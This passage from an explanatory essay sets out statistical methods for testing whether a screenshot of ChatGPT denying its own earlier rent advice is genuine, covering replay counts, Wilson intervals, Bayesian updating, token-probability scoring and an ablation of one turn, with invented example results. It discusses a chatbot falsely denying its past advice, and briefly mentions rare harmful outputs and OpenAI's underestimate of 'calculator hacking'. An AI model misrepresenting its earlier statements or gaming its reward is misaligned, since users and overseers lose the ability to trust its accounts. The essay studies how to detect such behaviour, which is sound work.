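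The archived file may still not be the model that answered on 26 April. A provider could settle this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each model when it enters service. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the expert could check the archived weights against the published hash. Without one, the expert can confirm which file the company ran in the test, but has to take the company's word that the same file served the tenant.

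## What a match or a failed match proves

Few disputes involve a test on an archived model. The sceptic usually has a public API, a copied transcript and a count, such as no denials in 20 replays. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same test would reproduce a denial that had really occurred.

### Twenty replays and no denial

Suppose the model denies the rent advice in 2 percent of its replies to this history. Each replay has a 98 percent chance of missing the denial, so 20 independent replays all miss it 67 percent of the time (0.98^20). The number of replays n that gives a probability C of seeing a behaviour at least once, if it occurs at rate p, is

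n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a 2 percent rate and a 95 percent chance, n comes to 148.3, so the sceptic needs 149 replays.

The same calculation can be run backwards to find which rates are compatible with 0 in 20. A rate of 13.9 percent would produce 20 misses in a row 5 percent of the time, so it is the 95 percent upper bound. A model that denies its advice to one tenant in eight could still pass this test.

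The usual standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed proportion, gives zero when there are no denials, as if 20 replays had proved that the model never denies anything. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that intervals of this kind are too narrow even with 100 data points, where the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true value 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours the Wilson interval, whose coverage stayed close to 95 percent at every sample size from 15 to 100. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, had only 69 percent coverage at 15, and resampling 20 zeros can only produce more zeros. For 0 in 20, the Wilson interval runs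 from 0 to 16.1 percent. Its upper limit is slightly higher than 13.9 percent because it allows for error in both directions.

To get from a rate to a verdict on the tenant, the sceptic needs Bayes' rule:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if genuine) / P(result if invented)

Suppose the sceptic starts with an even chance that the report is genuine. If it is, the model denies the advice 2 percent of the time, and 20 replays have about a 67 percent chance of producing no denial. If the tenant invented the denial, the model never denies the advice, and 20 replays are certain to produce none. After 20 replays without a denial, the odds that the report is genuine are therefore 0.67 to 1, so the chance falls only from 50 to 40 percent.

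| Denial rate if the report is genuine | Chance that 20 replays all miss it | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance the report is genuine after 0 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 29 | 10.8% |
| 5% | 35.8% | 59 | 26.4% |
| 2% | 66.8% | 149 | 40.0% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 2,995 | 49.5% |

A sceptic who calls the screenshot a fake after 20 replays without a match is therefore assuming that a genuine denial would be common. The calculation also favours the sceptic, because it ignores the possibility that a tenant invented a denial by a model that really does deny its advice 2 percent of the time. In that case, getting no matches in 20 replays is equally likely whether or not she is honest, so the chance that the screenshot is genuine stays at 50 percent.

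### Why rare replies end up in disputes

The rarity of a reply should not count against the person who reports it. The tenant is in this dispute because of the reply she got. Its rarity could fairly count against her if someone had picked her at random before she opened the app.

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day (United Nations University, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*), up from 1 billion in December 2024 (Digital Trends, *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*). If one message in a million gets a particular strange reply, about 2,500 people see it every day. If one in a thousand of them publishes it, more than 900 genuine cases appear in a year. How likely any one screenshot is to be genuine depends on how that number compares with the number of people who forge the same reply.

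Few of those messages ask a chatbot about its own earlier advice. If one in 10,000 does, that is 250,000 questions a day, and the chatbot would have to answer 1 percent of them with a false denial to reach 2,500 cases.

The sceptic would need about 3 million replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million reply. If the conversation were 13,500 tokens long, those replays would use about 40 billion tokens of input. OpenAI's own replays have the same limit. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10 percent).

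There is direct evidence that models can give replies so rare that a few replays would probably miss them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, taking one reply to each by greedy decoding and then sampling 10,000 more at a temperature of 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy reply to 1.6 percent of the requests, but at least one harmful reply to 74.0 percent of them in the 10,000 samples. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0 and 27.1 percent. An automated judge marked the replies, and a judge that is wrong once in 10,000 would create quite a few of these cases through its errors alone, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

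With an open model there is a cheaper route than brute force. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations so that the rare behaviour becomes common, sample from the altered model, and multiply each hit by

P(reply under the original model) / P(reply under the altered model)

If an altered model denied the advice in half its replies, and each denial was 5,000 times as likely as under the original model, the original's estimated denial rate would be 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of that size. A commercial API doesn't give the sceptic the access needed for this method.

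Selection also favours conversations with unusual context. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour, and argues that much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries where this chance is highest. Suppose a million tenants ask the disputed question. In 1,000 of the conversations, something in the context raises the chance of a denial to 30 percent, while in the rest the chance is 0.01 percent. The first group produces about 300 denials and the second about 100, so three-quarters of the denials come from a thousandth of the conversations. On these numbers, a genuine disputed conversation probably had an unusual context, and a replay that included it would often produce denials. If a replay produces none, missing context should be considered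 at least as seriously as a false report by the tenant.

### What more replays can't fix

All these bounds account only for sampling error and assume that the replay draws from the same distribution of replies as the app did. If the app had dropped turn 4, and 3,000 replays that included turn 4 produced no denials, the upper bound of 0.1 percent would apply to the denial rate with turn 4 included, which may differ from the rate in the app.

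The sceptic can put this doubt into the calculation. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the replay lacks whatever caused a genuine denial, so that it would never produce one, and otherwise the rate is 2 percent. The chance of no denials in n replays of a genuine conversation is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.98^n

If the report starts with a 50 percent chance of being genuine, finding no matches in 20 replays lowers that to 43 percent, and finding none in 149 lowers it to 25 percent. No number of replays can bring it below 23 percent. To lower it further, the sceptic has to reduce the 30 percent chance that the replay set-up is wrong, by finding out which model answered or how long the original conversation was. OpenAI's 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking is a real example, since more replays through the same faulty set-up would only have made the wrong figure more precise.

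The formulas also assume that the replays are independent. Twenty runs at temperature zero are close to one run repeated 20 times. Changing the wording doesn't solve this, because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Ten replays of each of five wordings therefore aren't equivalent to 50 replays of the tenant's question. Bowyer and colleagues show that intervals are too narrow when the analysis ignores this kind of grouping.

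Grading errors can also increase the number of replays needed. If the grading rule misses a third of denials, a true denial rate of 2 percent looks like 1.3 percent, and the sceptic needs 224 replays instead of 149 for the same confidence.

### When the replay does produce a denial

One denial is enough to refute the claim that this model would never deny its own advice, but it doesn't authenticate the transcript.

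A match can still count in the tenant's favour, but how much depends on what a forger would have known. Suppose a replay of a genuine conversation would produce the denial 80 percent of the time, allowing for an imperfect set-up. Suppose also that a careless forger, who invents a fault without checking whether the model has it, would happen to pick a real one 20 percent of the time. A match is then four times as likely if the report is genuine, which raises a 50 percent chance that it is genuine to 80 percent. But a forger who tested the history on the API and published only once it worked would also produce a match, so a match is no evidence for the tenant against that kind of forger. The replies in the transcript may also have made the denial more likely, whoever wrote them.

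A claim to have reproduced the behaviour has to include the number of attempts. "I reproduced it" could mean 1 denial in 1 replay or 1 in 149, and if denials occur in 2 percent of replays, 149 replays will probably produce at least one. Both results show that the behaviour is possible, but only the first gives any reason to think it is common.

### Scoring the recorded reply

Waiting for a rare reply to recur is wasteful if the investigator can score the recorded one, as a provider could with an archived model. The score is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

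log P(reply) = Σ_t log p(token_t | history, earlier tokens of the reply)

Scoring existing text doesn't require the model to generate anything. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that processing text this way is often three to five times faster, in tokens per second, than generating it. Outsiders are mostly limited to scoring with open-weight models.

The total probability of a long reply is always minuscule, so it is only useful in comparison with other replies. A reasonable comparison uses the average log probability per token in each of 50 fresh replies to the same history. Suppose those averages range from −0.30 to −0.18. A recorded reply at −0.24 looks ordinary, and one at −0.90 would stand out. The comparison should also allow for harmless variation in hardware and software. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a calibration set of outputs from every set-up they consider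 acceptable. Fu and colleagues measured slight shifts in token probabilities from run to run, so small differences in score are not meaningful.

If the original random seed is known, the test becomes far sharper. Karvonen and colleagues add the same seeded noise to the model's scores that the sampler would have added, then measure how far the recorded token falls behind the winner:

gap = (score + noise of the winning token) − (score + noise of the recorded token)

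The gap is zero when the two tokens match, which happened for more than 98 percent of tokens in tests. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a provider that had compressed a model's weights to 4 bits. The tenant has no seed, so only a provider that kept one can use this version.

A low score is weak evidence of forgery, mostly because the investigator has to guess the context. Suppose the model gives "never" a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the disputed point when turn 4 is in its context, and 60 percent when it isn't. If the app dropped turn 4, "never" was the most likely word, but it will still score low against the full transcript. A genuine reply can also score low because the investigator doesn't have the hidden reasoning it followed from, or because the replay uses a different model snapshot.

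One unlikely word in a long reply proves little. If each position has a 1 percent chance of producing an improbable token, a 300-token reply has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one.

A high score shows only that the model could have produced the reply, not that it did. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about checks on a model's internal states.

Scoring also measures the probability of only one wording, while the dispute is about a behaviour that could be worded in many ways. Jones and colleagues treat the probability of a specific output as an efficient proxy that may not reflect how often the model shows the behaviour. For example, "I never recommended withholding rent" might have a probability of 0.5 percent, while all wordings of the denial together have a probability of 10 percent.

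### Removing turn 4

Replay works best for comparing explanations. Every error in the set-up affects a single denial rate. If the sceptic runs two versions of the history on the same model with the same settings, most of those errors affect both versions, so the difference between the two denial rates is easier to trust than either rate alone.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, built a general method on this idea. If part of the context led the model to a statement, removing that part should substantially change the response. They measure the change as a drop in log probability:

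drop = log P(reply | full context) − log P(reply | context without that part)

Without access to probabilities, the sceptic can run two versions of the history and count the denials each produces. The first version contains turns 1 to 29 and the disputed question. The second is identical except that it omits turn 4, which includes the tenant's message and the reply with the rent advice. The sceptic runs each version 50 times, alternating between them so that any change on the server affects both.

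| History supplied | Denials in 50 replies | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| Without turn 4 | 31 | 48% to 74% |

These results are invented, but chance could not plausibly produce a gap this large. By Fisher's exact test, which compares two counts, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 2 in 100 billion if turn 4 made no difference. For this model and this history, the likelihood of a denial depends largely on whether turn 4 is in the context.

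That makes trimming a good explanation of the tenant's screenshot. A denial was about 31 times as likely if the app had lost turn 4 as if it had kept it (62 percent against 2 percent). The probability of trimming still depends on the length of the conversation. If it starts at one in ten, as assumed earlier, a genuine denial raises it to 78 percent.

The experiment also helps the tenant's case. With the 10 percent chance of trimming, the overall chance of a genuine denial is 8 percent (0.1 × 0.62 + 0.9 × 0.02), four times the rate with the full history alone. The odds that her report is genuine are therefore four times what the sceptic would have calculated from the first row.

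The replay doesn't prove that the app trimmed anything. Someone could have forged turn 4 and inserted it into a real conversation in which the chatbot correctly denied having given the advice. The replay can't distinguish this from trimming, because in both cases the original model didn't have turn 4 in its context when it wrote turn 30. The 31 denials also don't help identify the model that answered the tenant. Without turn 4 the denial is more or less true, so almost any sensible model would produce it.

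As a second control, the sceptic could remove another turn of similar length, such as one about the tenant's budget, to test whether the effect is specific to turn 4. If denials stay near 1 in 50, the effect comes from removing the rent advice rather than from leaving a gap in the conversation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also mention replacing the removed text with a placeholder, which would keep the number of turns the same.

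Later turns may repeat the advice, which probably explains why 19 of the 50 replies without turn 4 were not denials. If turn 9 begins "Since you'll be withholding rent", the model can still infer the advice it supposedly gave. *Tokengeist* addresses this by tracing a statement back through each reply that restated it. On its benchmark, this recursive tracing found 82 to 94 percent of the original sources, while single-pass methods found 11 to 38 percent. The method needs only the transcript, which an open model can read, so the sceptic could use it to find and remove every turn that carries the advice forward. If the app had replaced the first twelve turns with a summary, removing turn 4 alone would poorly reproduce the model's original input anyway, so the sceptic should also test a summary.

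The sceptic needs to replay more conversations in both versions to find out whether the effect extends beyond one tenant. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) uses this paired design. It rewrites one message from a participant, keeps the history and the assistant fixed, and checks whether the assistant's next turn changes in the predicted way. It uses McNemar's exact test, which ignores pairs where both versions gave the same result. If, out of 40 conversations, 18 produced a denial only without the advice and 2 produced one only with it, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 times in 10,000.

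### A report that others can check

Whoever runs the replay should set the grading rule and the number of runs before looking at any results. Williams and colleagues give a good example of how to handle later changes. They registered their predictions in March 2026, improved their software, and filed revised predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found that they had typed one earlier rate as 74 cases per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made their method look better. They corrected the error and published the results from each stage.

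Pu and colleagues also report when they collected their main data: between 1 and 22 April 2026, after the latest update to GPT-5.3 Instant and before the release of GPT-5.5. They give the model names and main settings, but left the remaining parameters at their defaults. Defaults can change, so it is safer to record the values.

If the tenant's conversation of 26 April 2025 were replayed on the nearest surviving snapshot and produced the invented results above, the report could look like this.

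| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of replay | 10 November 2026, 14:00 to 15:10 UTC |
| Disputed conversation | ChatGPT, 26 April 2025, shown as GPT-4o; text supplied by the tenant |
| Model identifier | gpt-4o-2024-11-20, through OpenAI's own API |
| Settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, no seed, no tools, limit of 1,000 tokens per reply |
| Context supplied | No system prompt, memory or files. Version A: turns 1–29 and the disputed question. Version B: the same without turn 4 |
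| Number of runs | 50 per version, fixed on 9 November, in alternating order |
| Grading rule | "Denial" if the reply states that the chatbot did not recommend withholding rent; "unclear" if it calls the advice one option among several; otherwise "acknowledgement". Two graders, who did not know the version |
| Outcomes, version A | 1 denial, 47 acknowledgements, 2 unclear |
| Outcomes, version B | 31 denials, 12 acknowledgements, 7 unclear |
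| Departures from plan | Four requests timed out and the sceptic repeated them; the graders disagreed on three replies and a third person decided |
| Materials | All 100 replies, with the exact requests |

The conclusion should claim no more than the entries support:

With the published history, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 denied in 1 of 50 replies that it had recommended withholding rent. Without turn 4, it denied this in 31 of 50. Losing turn 4 from ChatGPT's context could explain the denial. However, OpenAI no longer offers the model that answered on 26 April 2025, and the replay did not include the app's instructions or the tenant's memory. The results do not show whether the app lost turn 4 or whether the transcript is genuine.
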